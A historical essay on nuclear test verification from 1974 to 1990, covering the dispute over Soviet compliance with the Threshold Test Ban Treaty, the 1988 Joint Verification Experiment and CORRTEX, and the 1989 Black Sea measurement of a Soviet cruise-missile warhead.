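The accuracy standard had also become stricter. In 1974 "a factor of two" meant that 90 per cent of readings would fall within a factor of two of the true yield, which is equivalent to a factor of about 2.5 by the later convention. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted this because they thought a long series of illegal tests would be detected, and a single one would gain the Soviet Union little. In the 1980s the Reagan administration asked for a factor of 1.3, the accuracy it claimed for CORRTEX, its preferred on-site method.

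### The case that the Soviet Union was cheating

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began to report Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the centre's estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. This caution was reasonable for an intelligence service, but it meant legal tests near the limit would often look like violations.

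Soon afterwards the largest Soviet tests, which had reached magnitude 5.8 just after the limit took effect, rose to 6.2. Some American officials found the timing suspicious. The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson reported in *U.S. Can't Tell if Russia Cheats on Test Ban* (1982) that intelligence experts suspected a leak to the Kremlin about the new way of calculating yields.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) argued in more detail that the Soviet Union had cheated. Heritage, a conservative think tank in Washington, conceded that estimates of any single yield were uncertain. But estimates for tests at the same site share the same bias, so seismologists can compare them reliably, and the tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those before. If the earlier tests had been near 150 kilotons, the later ones were near 300. For the later ones to be legal, the Soviet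 Union must have spent almost three years testing at less than half of what the treaty allowed, which Heritage found incredible. It added that Moscow was deploying missiles with warheads in the megaton range and was unlikely to have done so without large tests. Heritage did not trust the treaty's data exchange either, since Soviet officials could supply false yields, and it wanted Americans to take measurements at the Soviet site.

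The comparison between earlier and later tests is sound, but it shows only that yields rose, not that they exceeded 150 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that Soviet tests in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and that some seismologists thought the Soviet Union had moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya. Both that explanation and the assumption that the Soviet Union would test up to the limit from the first day were speculative. The argument from missiles is weaker. The director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory testified in 1987 that the United States had gathered the data for its new large warheads just before the limit began, and that his laboratory normally assumed the Soviet Union had done the same.

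The seismic evidence implied that American estimates were still too high by a factor of two, even after the 1977 correction had cut them roughly in half. In Evernden and Marsh's formula, raising the correction from 0.2 to 0.45 halves the estimated yield again. Heritage also thought such a large remaining error implausible.

### The reviews that disagreed

In March 1987 Reagan told Congress that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation" of the treaty, a charge his administration had made before. Most of the specialists who had examined the seismic record disagreed, including scientists at Livermore, which designed nuclear weapons and had no obvious motive to excuse the Soviet Union. The laboratory had found no evidence of cheating, according to its internal documents. Less than two weeks before Reagan's report, a Livermore official told the Senate that the laboratory's statistical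 studies pointed to Soviet compliance. Lynn Sykes also concluded, in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (1987), that the usual estimates of Soviet yields were too high.

The Office of Technology Assessment counted about ten Soviet tests, out of more than 200, that might appear to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the correction used. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. The office also published calculations by Sykes and colleagues for the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. With a bias correction of 0.35, their P waves gave yields from 140 to 176 kilotons, with an average of 153. Including surface waves where possible lowered the average to 150. This is roughly what one would expect from a country testing up to the limit.

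Evernden and Marsh's own results, however, put the largest Soviet tests above the 150-kiloton limit. Even with a correction of 0.45, these tests averaged about 175 kilotons, and random error in that average was only 5 to 10 kilotons. They suspected that some property of the rock or a small fault in the formula explained the excess, but acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated this. They also argued that testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150 would bring no technical advantage. Sykes got lower yields with a smaller correction, which suggests that the two groups were using different conversion formulas. Researchers could determine which formula was right only by using data from Soviet explosions of known yield.

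The administration was therefore entitled to say that it could not be sure the Soviet Union had complied, but it went further and called violations likely. In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, justified this to a House committee by saying that the United States aimed to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt and could not yet do so. But a failure to prove compliance is not evidence of a breach. Even if the Soviet Union had complied, it could not have cleared itself of a charge made on this basis without changing how the Americans measured its tests. In February 1990 George Bush's administration softened the claim, saying that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

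Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the dispute over accuracy was largely a way to delay a complete test ban, and that this was possible because the agencies that judged whether a treaty could be verified also wanted to keep testing. The administration's attitude to new data gives their conclusion some support.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined it, but Reagan declined. On 28 May 1986, during the halt, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations near each country's main test site. American and Soviet scientists would run the stations together and publish the data. Neither government's arms control negotiators were party to the agreement.

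Work on the stations around Semipalatinsk began in July 1986 with a team from the University of California at San Diego, and stations near the Nevada site came later. Thomas Cochran, who worked on the project for the NRDC, writes in *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban* (1988) that the Soviet Union had never before admitted American scientists for arms control verification.

Since the Soviet Union did not resume testing until February 1987, the stations at first had no nuclear explosions to record. The agreement instead called for the Soviet side to set off chemical explosions of known size near the test site. One had a yield of 0.01 kilotons, or ten tons of TNT. A station 255 kilometres away picked it up clearly, even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand were arriving at the same time.

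These calibration explosions let seismologists measure how well the rock around Semipalatinsk carried seismic waves, which until then they had inferred from far away. The recordings also included high frequencies that fade over long distances and might help to distinguish a small nuclear test from an earthquake. Seismologists still disagreed about how much these frequencies would help, and the Office of Technology Assessment expected the disagreement to continue until there were stations across the whole Soviet Union. The explosions were less useful in the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, because a ten-ton blast is 15,000 times smaller than the largest legal test and could not establish how magnitude relates to yield near the limit.

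The project's main effect was that opponents of a test ban could no longer assume Moscow would refuse to have American instruments on Soviet soil. The Soviet side had agreed to this once before. In 1979 the United States proposed a station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviets accepted within months, but by then Washington had withdrawn the equipment under the export controls it imposed after the invasion of Afghanistan. By late 1988 the NRDC and the Academy had a station running at Obninsk and three more at Kislovodsk, Arti and Garm, far from the test site.

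In July 1987 the administration rejected a proposal from members of Congress for the US Geological Survey to install twelve seismic stations in the Soviet Union. That same year Barker complained to the Senate that seismologists had "no hard data" for their estimates of Soviet yields. In June 1988 the administration told a House committee that stations on Soviet territory would be of no practical use for checking seismic estimates against CORRTEX, and also that there was too little data to support the accuracy seismologists claimed. American universities did not wait for a treaty. In April 1988 their seismology consortium, IRIS, joined the Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy in a programme that planned about 20 stations, an early part of the networks that would later monitor for tests worldwide.

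Cochran claimed that the NRDC's work had "revolutionized the verification possibilities" throughout arms control. Its influence is hard to separate from Gorbachev's, since he had stopped testing and was seeking a ban before the first seismometer arrived. But official policy did move toward on-site measurement. In July 1987 Soviet negotiators invited American scientists to measure a nuclear explosion at the Soviet site, using seismometers and CORRTEX, in return for the same access in Nevada. Formal talks opened in Geneva that November, and in January 1988 government teams from each country visited the other's test site to prepare.

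## The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 and the ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The teams that visited the test sites in January 1988 were preparing for the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country would explode a nuclear device at its own site while the other measured the yield. Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze announced the plan on 9 December 1987, during Gorbachev's summit with Reagan in Washington. They signed the full agreement in Moscow at the end of May 1988. It ran to 105 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

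Each government hoped to persuade the other to accept its method. On the day of the first explosion, the White House said it wanted to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine American use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). Soviet officials preferred distant seismometers, which did not require foreigners at the test site. The agreement set the yield of each explosion between 100 and 150 kilotons, close to the treaty's limit, according to Soviet press reports translated by the US government in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1988).

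### Preparing the test sites

The first Soviet delegation arrived exhausted and unfriendly. In *Interview with Troy Ernest Wade II, June 16, 2004*, Wade (2004) recalled escorting it from New York to Nevada as the Energy Department's senior weapons official. In Las Vegas, the chief Soviet negotiator, Igor Palenykh, told the press, in effect, that his side did not trust the United States or believe the measurements could be made. Many workers at the Nevada site resented the visitors. Wade said both delegations included intelligence officers.

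CORRTEX needed a very straight hole beside the one holding the bomb, and the Soviet hosts warned that they could not drill one. The Americans told them to try, found that the hole was crooked, and offered to drill it themselves. Wade expected a refusal, because this meant bringing a drilling rig, its crew and all their supplies to a closed military site, but the Soviet side agreed. American military transports flew the equipment to Semipalatinsk with Soviet navigators on board. Wade estimated that the hole cost about $12 million.

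On 28 June the two governments exchanged rock samples and data on five past explosions each, including their yields and the geology of the sites. American officials had never seen Soviet yield data before. The same day, William Burns was defending the charge of Soviet violations before a House committee.

Both sides guarded their secrets. The Los Angeles Times reported that Americans in Nevada could not enter the fenced Soviet trailer camp without an invitation, and that signs near the cables running to the bomb warned of deadly force. The United States carried out six other nuclear tests during the Soviet team's stay, and kept the team in Mercury, the site's base town, during those tests. In July, Soviet inspectors searching American luggage at Semipalatinsk found tools, wire, and samples of soil and rock from the test site. American officials called it a misunderstanding, but the three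 people responsible did not go back.

The Nevada explosion, named Kearsarge, took place 616 metres underground on 17 August, with 45 Soviet personnel at the site. The Soviet explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, at a depth of 642 metres, with 46 American specialists at the site and journalists from several countries four kilometres away. At each site, both countries measured the shock wave close to the bomb and recorded the explosion at their own distant seismic stations. The Soviet close-in method reportedly used a series of switches that the shock wave destroyed in turn. The chief American negotiator, Paul Robinson, put his country's costs at about $25 million, including the Nevada explosion. The Soviet side spent an estimated 20 million roubles.

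### How CORRTEX works

CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments) estimates the yield of an explosion by timing its shock wave close to the bomb. A larger explosion drives a faster wave through the surrounding rock. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb 1988) describes the procedure.

A crew drills a "satellite hole" beside the bomb's hole and slightly deeper. For a yield near 150 kilotons, the bottom of the satellite hole should be no more than about 10 metres from the centre of the explosion. Technicians then lower a cable into it, which the shock wave will crush from the bottom up. Surface equipment sends electrical pulses down the cable, one every 10 to 90 microseconds. Each pulse bounces back from the point where the wave has crushed the cable, and its round-trip time shows how much cable is left.

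Analysts next work out how far the wave has travelled from the bomb. Suppose the satellite hole is vertical and lies a distance *d* to the side. If *L*₀ is the length of cable down to the point that the wave crushes first, and *L* is the length left at a later moment, the radius of the shock wave *R* follows from Pythagoras's theorem:

*R* = √[*d*² + (*L*₀ − *L*)²]

Finally, they fit the radii to a formula drawn from earlier American tests. With *R* in metres, the time since detonation *t* in milliseconds and the yield *q* in kilotons, one version is

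*R* = 6.29 *q*^(1/3) (*t*/*q*^(1/3))^0.475

At a given moment, the radius in this formula grows only as *q* to the power 0.175. The estimated yield therefore depends on the radius to the power 1/0.175, or about 5.7, so an error of 1 per cent in the radius produces an error of nearly 6 per cent in the yield. For a 150-kiloton explosion, analysts use the part of the record in which the wave is between 11 and 24 metres from the bomb. At 17 metres, an error of one metre is about 6 per cent of the radius, which produces an error of 34 per cent in the yield, or about 50 kilotons. At 11 metres, Lamb puts the yield error from the same one-metre error at 77 kilotons.

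The electronics contribute little to this error, since they locate the crushing point to within about five centimetres. It is harder to know where the cable lies in relation to the bomb. A lean of less than a tenth of a degree puts the bottom of a 650-metre hole a metre out of place. This is why the Americans insisted on drilling their own holes and why crews survey such holes with lasers or gyroscopes. If the cable wanders inside its hole, the wave also seems faster than it is, and the yield estimate is too high.

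The method has other weaknesses that a survey cannot fix. The formula works because, for part of its journey, the shock wave moves at much the same rate through the rocks in which the United States had tested, most of them in Nevada. Nobody fully understood why, and it is not true of all rocks. For one small explosion in loose sediment, the formula's estimates averaged only 60 per cent of the true yield. The shape of the explosion also affects the estimate. American test canisters could be 15 metres long, and van der Vink and Paine report that placing the bomb at one end could change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. Inspectors cannot know by themselves how the host has arranged its test, so they have to rely on agreed limits and on being allowed to look.

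The Reagan administration based its claim that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 on four experiments with satellite holes in Nevada. The claim applied only to rock similar to what American scientists had tested in before, a condition officials often left out in public. Outsiders could hardly check the claim because all CORRTEX data were still classified when Lamb wrote.

CORRTEX also requires far more access than seismology. Inspectors might spend ten weeks at the host's test site and would need to examine the outside of the canister. Their cables could pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, which contains information about the bomb's design. The Americans had built their recorders to avoid capturing it. According to Wade, the companion treaty of 1976 addressed the same worry by having the inspecting country send two complete sets of equipment. The host could take them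 apart and choose which one the inspectors would use. Neither country ever used this procedure.

### The Nevada readings

In September 1988 the Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured the Nevada explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the United States over the treaty limit. There were two readings, probably because the Americans had run cables down both the satellite hole and the bomb's own hole. The Soviet news agency TASS reported, under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'", that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The State Department maintained that the explosion was within the limit, and Robinson said it clearly was.

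The CORRTEX readings did not prove a breach. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, 95 per cent of measurements of a 140-kiloton explosion would fall between 108 and 182 kilotons. About one in five would be 155 kilotons or more, and about one in eight would be 163 or more. The second reading adds little confirmation because both came from the same explosion, and any fault in the formula would have affected both. The treaty also came with an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, since designers cannot predict a yield exactly.

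Robinson may have had better evidence than CORRTEX. A country can measure the yield of its own test by analysing the radioactive debris, a method that reveals too much about the bomb to share with inspectors. But nobody outside the two governments could check his statement, and Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, contradicted it in 2005, when he told a Russian newspaper that the yield had been 180 kilotons. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (Timerbaev, 2007) repeats this and adds that the Americans were upset and asked the Soviet side to keep quiet. Roland Timerbaev had helped negotiate the 1974 treaty but did not help draft the new protocols.

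The CORRTEX readings cannot be used to choose between 140 and 180 kilotons, because they lie about halfway between the two in proportional terms. Mikhailov's figure is hard to reconcile with what TASS reported at the time, when Moscow had little reason to spare Washington embarrassment. But Moscow did have a reason to publicise a seismic reading that matched the plan, so the TASS figure is not strong evidence either. The episode shows how CORRTEX might have worked in a real dispute. Between 1976 and 1985, by Timerbaev's count, the United States sent the Soviet Union 13 inquiries about possible breaches and received eight. CORRTEX would have narrowed the range of doubt in such cases, but tests near 150 kilotons would still have produced some readings above that limit.

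The seismologists Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990) published their own estimate of the Soviet explosion's yield in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion of the joint verification experiment*. They measured Lg waves, which travel through the earth's upper crust, at four stations within 750 kilometres of the site and obtained 118 kilotons. This was within the announced range of 100 to 150 kilotons, but they could not compare it with the true yield, which the US government would not publish.

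### The withheld yields

The United States now had the yield of the Soviet explosion and, from the June exchange, the yields of the five earlier Soviet tests. Seismologists had lacked these calibration figures throughout the dispute. According to a sworn account by Thomas Cochran of the NRDC, he asked Viktor Karpov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, about the yields in 1989, and Karpov said that Soviet negotiators had proposed publishing them but the Americans had refused.

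The NRDC and a lawyers' group sued the Energy Department for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. A former American ambassador to the talks declared that the two sides had never agreed to release them, without saying which side had objected. The department argued that the law did not require it to negotiate for permission. The judge replied that if the Soviet Union had already consented, there was nothing left to negotiate. The department then called the evidence of Soviet consent hearsay, but refused to disclose what it knew of the Soviet position because it had learned this through confidential diplomacy. The court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union broke up.

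Soviet scientists published details of 96 explosions at Semipalatinsk in a Soviet journal in 1989, without waiting for the outcome. The article, which Mikhailov co-authored, gave yields for many of them. Ringdal (1989) soon began comparing those yields with Lg waves recorded at NORSAR, a seismic array in Norway. Van der Vink and Paine plotted four of the explosions in the same way, and all four fell within a factor of 1.3, the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. Four is a small sample, and the six yields that Washington withheld would have raised it to ten. Still, the result supports the Office of Technology Assessment's forecast for a calibrated site.

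### The 1990 protocol

After the second explosion, each government claimed success for its own method. In a statement of 14 September, the White House said the tests had shown CORRTEX to be effective and not intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). Palenykh told a Soviet newspaper that seismology must play the leading role, but that negotiators should look for a way to combine the two methods. They eventually did so in a new verification protocol, which the two governments signed on 1 June 1990. The protocol bases the inspecting country's rights on the planned yield of each test (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, 1974).

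| Planned yield | What the inspecting country may do |
|---|---|
| Above 50 kilotons | Measure the shock wave on site, take readings at designated seismic stations, or both; it may carry out an on-site inspection if it does not measure the shock wave |
| Above 35 and up to 50 kilotons | Carry out an on-site inspection to check the conditions of the test and the host's data |
| 35 kilotons or less | Rely on its own satellites and distant seismometers |

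Negotiators made an exception so that inspectors would get some practice even if the host held only small tests. In each of the first five years, if the host planned fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons, the other country could still measure the shock wave at two of the host's largest tests. Negotiators also made a rule for awkwardly shaped explosions, which CORRTEX could measure inaccurately. If a host planned one above 50 kilotons, the inspecting country could demand a second, standard test, measure it on site, and use the result to calibrate its seismic estimate of the awkwardly shaped one. CORRTEX thus became partly a way to improve seismology, which the administration had called inadequate.

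The Senate approved the treaty and its companion on 25 September 1990. The vote was 98 to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*, and both treaties entered into force on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment's success with bringing about ratification, though the procedures contributed more than the measurements did. The Nevada readings had not shown that CORRTEX was better than seismology, and Moscow had offered on-site measurement a year before the first explosion. But the two sides now knew that they could drill the holes, protect their secrets and work at each other's sites for months, and they could write rules from that experience. The unanimous vote also suggests that senators had few objections left once a president wanted the treaty.

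The United States never used the protocol to measure a Soviet test. It had the right to measure only tests held on or after 29 June 1991, 200 days after the treaty took effect. The last Soviet test had taken place on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty took effect, and Gorbachev announced a moratorium in October 1991. American testing continued until autumn 1992, so for about fifteen months only Soviet and then Russian inspectors had tests to measure. The explosion of September 1988 was therefore the only Soviet test on which the Americans used CORRTEX.

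### Whether the experiment delayed a full test ban

Van der Vink and Paine's charge of deliberate delay also applies to the administration's emphasis on CORRTEX. The method works only when the host announces a test and lets inspectors prepare for it, so it cannot detect a secret one. Lamb thought CORRTEX could be useful for the 150-kiloton limit but agreed that it was irrelevant to a ban on all tests. Seismology can be used to verify both the limit and a ban. By treating CORRTEX as essential and seismology as inadequate, the administration could spend years on verification without getting closer to verifying a ban.

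Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post on nuclear policy at the Pentagon, wrote in September 1988 that opponents of a test ban within the government saw the limitations of CORRTEX as an advantage, because the more time negotiators spent on it, the easier it would be to resist demands for a ban. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* much the same. The administration also called the Office of Technology Assessment's study "flawed" before a House committee, but produced no technical evidence when the committee asked for it. The chairman complained about this in a foreword to the published hearing.

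Officially, verification had to come first. In December 1988 the White House (1988) promised that, once the treaties were ratified, the United States would "immediately propose" talks on limiting and ultimately ending nuclear tests, alongside a programme to reduce and eliminate nuclear weapons. Wade also remembered that Reagan wanted a complete ban and told officials to find a way to verify one. But on the day of the Nevada explosion, the White House had said that the country must keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. When George Bush's administration sent the treaties to the Senate in 1990, it asked for an undefined period of experience with them before considering any further limits, which is difficult to reconcile with the promise of immediate talks.

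The evidence that some officials wanted delay is therefore strong, but it is less clear that the experiment caused much of that delay. Reagan had already refused to join Gorbachev's moratorium, and neither he nor Bush would probably have negotiated a ban even if CORRTEX had never existed. The experiment gave them a temporary answer to their critics. Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992, and the Congressional Research Service records that Bill Clinton extended it and decided in 1995 to seek a complete ban. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that Soviet negotiators had gone along because they did not want to offend Washington while they were seeking cuts in other weapons.

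Many participants valued the experiment for the personal contacts it created. Mikhailov thought its main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists", a remark quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had not worked together before, and people on both sides trace their later cooperation to these months. When the Soviet Union collapsed, staff from the American laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos went to help in the closed Soviet weapons cities. Wade believed this would have been much harder without the relationships formed in 1988.

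These recollections come from people who were proud of their work, but the contacts were real and outlasted the dispute over yields. The contacts do not count against van der Vink and Paine's argument, because weapons scientists could get on well with each other and still want to keep testing. Van der Vink and Paine suspected that the Soviet weapons laboratories welcomed CORRTEX because they wanted to keep testing and saw it as a way to relieve domestic pressure for a ban.

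## The Black Sea warhead measurement of 1989 and the official trials before START

Most of the other cuts that Soviet negotiators wanted were in long-range nuclear weapons, the subject of the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START). By mid-1989 the two governments had about 400 pages of draft treaty, but they still disagreed over sea-launched cruise missiles, small winged weapons fired from ships and submarines. The United States maintained that nobody could verify a limit on the nuclear-armed ones. In July 1989 a group of private American scientists tested part of that claim by measuring the radiation from a warhead on a Soviet cruiser. In September the governments agreed to hold official trials of methods for verifying START.

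### The dispute over cruise missiles at sea

A sea-launched nuclear cruise missile could hit strategic targets with little warning, and almost any ship could carry one. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) adds that nuclear and conventional versions often looked identical, and their manufacture and testing were hard to monitor.

The Soviet government argued that limits on other long-range weapons could become meaningless if sea-launched cruise missiles were not limited too. It thought such limits could be verified, and proposed a joint experiment in detecting warheads on ships. The United States was ahead in deploying the missiles and, as Fetter and von Hippel explain in *The Black Sea Experiment*, felt no urgency about limiting them. The US Navy also objected that Soviet inspectors with detectors would undermine its policy of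 refusing to confirm or deny that any ship carried nuclear weapons. It had adopted that policy because many foreign ports were sensitive about them.

In *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start*, Thomas Cochran of the NRDC, the environmental group behind the private seismic stations in Kazakhstan, accused the US government of doing nothing after it had reluctantly agreed at the December 1987 summit to begin joint experiments on verifying limits on these missiles. The commitment may have been looser. The White House's *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on the Treaty on Strategic Offensive Arms* (1990) quotes the 1987 summit statement only as a pledge to seek "mutually acceptable and effective methods of verification". Either way, no official experiment had taken place by the summer of 1989.

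Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, proposed eliminating all tactical nuclear weapons at sea, including long-range cruise missiles, instead of only limiting them. In July 1988 a Soviet general, Nikolai Chervov, offered to give up all Soviet nuclear cruise missiles if the United States did the same. The U.S. Navy opposed both ideas because it worried that the Soviet Union could break such an agreement and rebuild its forces faster than the United States could.

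### Obtaining a warhead

Cochran planned the experiment with Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev on science. Cochran (2011) recalls in *The Black Sea Experiment* that they settled on it in spring 1988, on a flight home from a seismic demonstration near the Nevada test site. Soviet scientists were then arguing about how far away a detector could find a warhead. Valeri Barsukov, who directed the Soviet Academy's geochemistry institute, claimed that the range could be kilometres. A joint group of American and Soviet physicists calculated that even an unshielded warhead could be detected from only tens of metres away.

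Before spending $70,000 on detectors, Cochran phoned Velikhov to make sure he would have a real warhead to measure, and Velikhov promised him one. Yuli Khariton, who directed a Soviet weapons laboratory, objected strongly, and later told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that Gorbachev had overruled him. The US government also opposed the experiment. At a State Department briefing in June 1989, officials told the organisers that it could lead to Soviet inspections of American warships, which might reveal details of American warheads. Naval representatives and others also called the exercise meaningless, because a navy could shield its warheads, hide them below deck or keep them on shore.

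The cruiser *Slava* anchored off Yalta for the experiment on 5 July. The Soviet Navy had emptied 15 of the ship's 16 cruise missile tubes and left one nuclear-armed missile, a type NATO called the SS-N-12, in a forward tube. Three members of Congress and several journalists and KGB officers came to watch.

The SS-N-12, an anti-ship missile with a range of 300 nautical miles (about 555 kilometres), was not at issue in START. The two governments later defined a long-range missile as one that could fly more than 600 kilometres. The experiment could show how well detectors found a warhead in a launch tube, but not how inspectors would tell a long-range missile from a shorter-range one.

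### Identifying uranium and plutonium

Cochran's team of five brought two germanium detectors, one of which broke during the journey. The evening before the measurement, Cochran learned that his hosts would allow only ten minutes of recording. A KGB officer stood over the scientists to enforce the limit, but they added "setup" and "calibration" periods and collected about 24 minutes of data.

Their method relies on each radioactive isotope emitting gamma rays at its own set of energies. A gamma ray that deposits all its energy in a germanium crystal produces an electrical pulse proportional to that energy. An analyser sorts the pulses by size into thousands of narrow channels, and each isotope appears as sharp peaks, or lines, at known energies. The team's detector could separate lines about 2 kiloelectronvolts (keV) apart. The table gives the most informative lines.

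| Energy of the line | Isotope responsible | What the team inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 186 keV | Uranium-235 | The tube contained weapons uranium |
| 375 and 414 keV | Plutonium-239 | The tube contained weapons plutonium |
| 1,001 keV | Uranium-238, through a decay product | The line was weak, so the uranium was highly enriched |
| 2,614 keV | Uranium-232, through thallium-208 | Some of the uranium had been in a reactor |

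The detector lay on the launch tube at a spot the Soviet side had suggested, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. The team confirmed with a hand-held instrument that the count was highest there. The detector recorded 393 gamma rays a second above the warhead, 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 on the deck some 30 metres away. The lines at 186 and 414 keV were unmistakable, though together they accounted for fewer than four of the 393.

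An inspector could also ignore the energies and simply look for a high total count. Fetter and colleagues calculated the greatest distance at which this would work, *r*max, from the fact that radiation weakens with the square of distance:

*r*max = *r* √[(*C* − *B*)/(*C*min − *B*)]

Here *C* is the count rate at distance *r*, *B* is the background rate and *C*min is the lowest rate an inspector would accept as a detection. Above the warhead, *r* was 0.73 metres, *C* was 393 counts per second and *B* was about 22. If the background were perfectly steady, a ten-minute count could detect an excess of 0.8 counts per second, which gives a range of about 16 metres. But the ship's steel was slightly radioactive, and the background varied by a factor of two over 30 metres. If an inspector therefore required a reading of twice the background, the detector would have to be within three metres of the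 warhead.

Looking for lines avoids much of this problem, because ordinary materials contain hardly any uranium-235 or plutonium-239. It also prevents an inspector from mistaking other radioactive objects, such as depleted-uranium ammunition, for a warhead. The team estimated that a detector about four metres above the warhead could identify either isotope in ten minutes. To the side of the tube, the range fell to 1.5 metres for the uranium and three metres for the plutonium. An inspector would therefore have to board the ship and go almost up to the launcher, which the Navy wanted to prevent.

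### Helicopters and failed detectors

The Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy, which Velikhov directed, tried to detect the warhead from much further away. Weapons plutonium contains some plutonium-240, which emits neutrons as its nuclei split spontaneously. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 1990) describes how two helicopters with large neutron detectors flew slowly along the ship, one at about 30 metres and the other at about 76. Software divided the ship into ten zones and flagged any zone where the count exceeded the background by three standard deviations.

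On the closer pass, the zone containing the missile gave 6.9 neutrons a second above background, against a threshold of 2.5. A second zone only just reached its threshold, and the scientists marked it "maybe". On the more distant pass, the missile's zone gave 2.9 against a threshold of 2.7.

That second detection was partly luck. By the inverse-square rule, a signal of 6.9 at 30 metres should fall to about 1.1 at 76 metres, close to the figure Fetter and von Hippel give and well below the threshold. Another flight at the same distance could easily have missed the warhead. The designers' statement that the system could detect a single warhead at 100 to 150 metres therefore looks optimistic, at least for this warhead and one quick pass.

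The Soviet Navy had already used the system on foreign ships. Belyaev and colleagues report that in 1978 and 1979 it inspected several NATO vessels in the Mediterranean, including the aircraft carrier *America*, and found nuclear weapons on some American ships. Staff at the Kurchatov Institute later showed Cochran close-range photographs of American sailors on deck and told him that the helicopters could count unshielded warheads on deck to within one. Outsiders could not check these claims because the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny them. If they were even partly true, Soviet commanders had been learning for a decade what the US Navy was trying to keep from inspectors.

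Three more Soviet detectors operated close to the warhead, but they had poorer energy resolution than the American one and added little. Two others did not detect it. One, a large sodium iodide detector in a truck on the deck of another passing vessel, picked up the ship's radioactive steel but could not distinguish the warhead from it. The other, a gamma-ray telescope from Barsukov's institute, stayed on shore, and the *Slava* was too far out off Yalta for it to detect the warhead. Its operators said it had located the warhead from 12 metres in port a few days earlier.

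The Black Sea teams could not measure how often inspectors would be wrong, because there was only one missile and everyone involved knew where it was. The organisers of Field Test 34 had been able to do so by mixing fakes with real weapons and keeping the proportions secret. The Black Sea teams compared a loaded tube with an empty one, but they never had to search an unfamiliar ship or judge whether a ship was free of warheads.

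### Why shielding defeats passive detection

All these detectors were passive, meaning that they only recorded radiation the warhead gave off by itself. A host can therefore defeat them by absorbing that radiation first. The fraction *F* of gamma rays that passes straight through a layer of thickness *x* is

*F* = e^(−*μx*)

where *μ* depends on the material and on the energy of the gamma ray. Each added layer of the same thickness removes the same proportion of what is left, so a modest thickness can remove nearly everything. For the uranium-235 line at 186 keV, 1.7 millimetres of uranium metal would cut the signal a hundredfold. The line at 2,614 keV is much more penetrating, and hiding it from a detector outside the tube would take a thick layer of tungsten. The *Slava*'s tubes had a gap of about 12 centimetres above the missile, which in principle was enough.

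Inspectors could look for such a layer, or shine gamma rays through the tube and check whether too few came out. A host could also move the warhead, but Fetter and colleagues thought that crews could not take an assembled missile below deck on the *Slava*, and that refitting an American warhead at sea would make the missile unreliable. After reviewing the results, the American and Soviet scientists agreed that passive detectors would also work poorly near a ship's nuclear reactor, and with warheads that lacked uranium-232 or plutonium-240. Fetter and von Hippel point out that the *Slava*'s warhead was easy to find because its launcher was unshielded and stood in the open above the deck.

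These limitations matter more for a ban than the successful detections do, because inspectors enforcing a ban would mostly be trying to establish that no warheads are present. A line at 414 keV is good evidence of a warhead, but failing to detect the line is weak evidence that there is no warhead. Cochran accepted that passive detectors could not establish absence alone. He suggested placing active detectors, which send out radiation of their own, at the gates of missile depots on shore, putting tags and seals on missile canisters and launchers, and using passive detectors for challenge inspections of ships. That combination might have worked, but the experiment tested only the use of passive detectors on a ship.

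### What the spectrum disclosed

The team also wanted to answer the American government's worry that gamma measurements would give away warhead designs. They built mathematical models of the warhead and adjusted the thickness of each material until the predicted lines matched the measured ones. Many models fitted, because a change in one quantity could compensate for changes in others. The mass of plutonium, for example, could be anything from 3 to 6 kilograms. Fetter and colleagues concluded that passive detectors could not reveal sensitive design information if inspectors measured at only a few points and for less than an hour.

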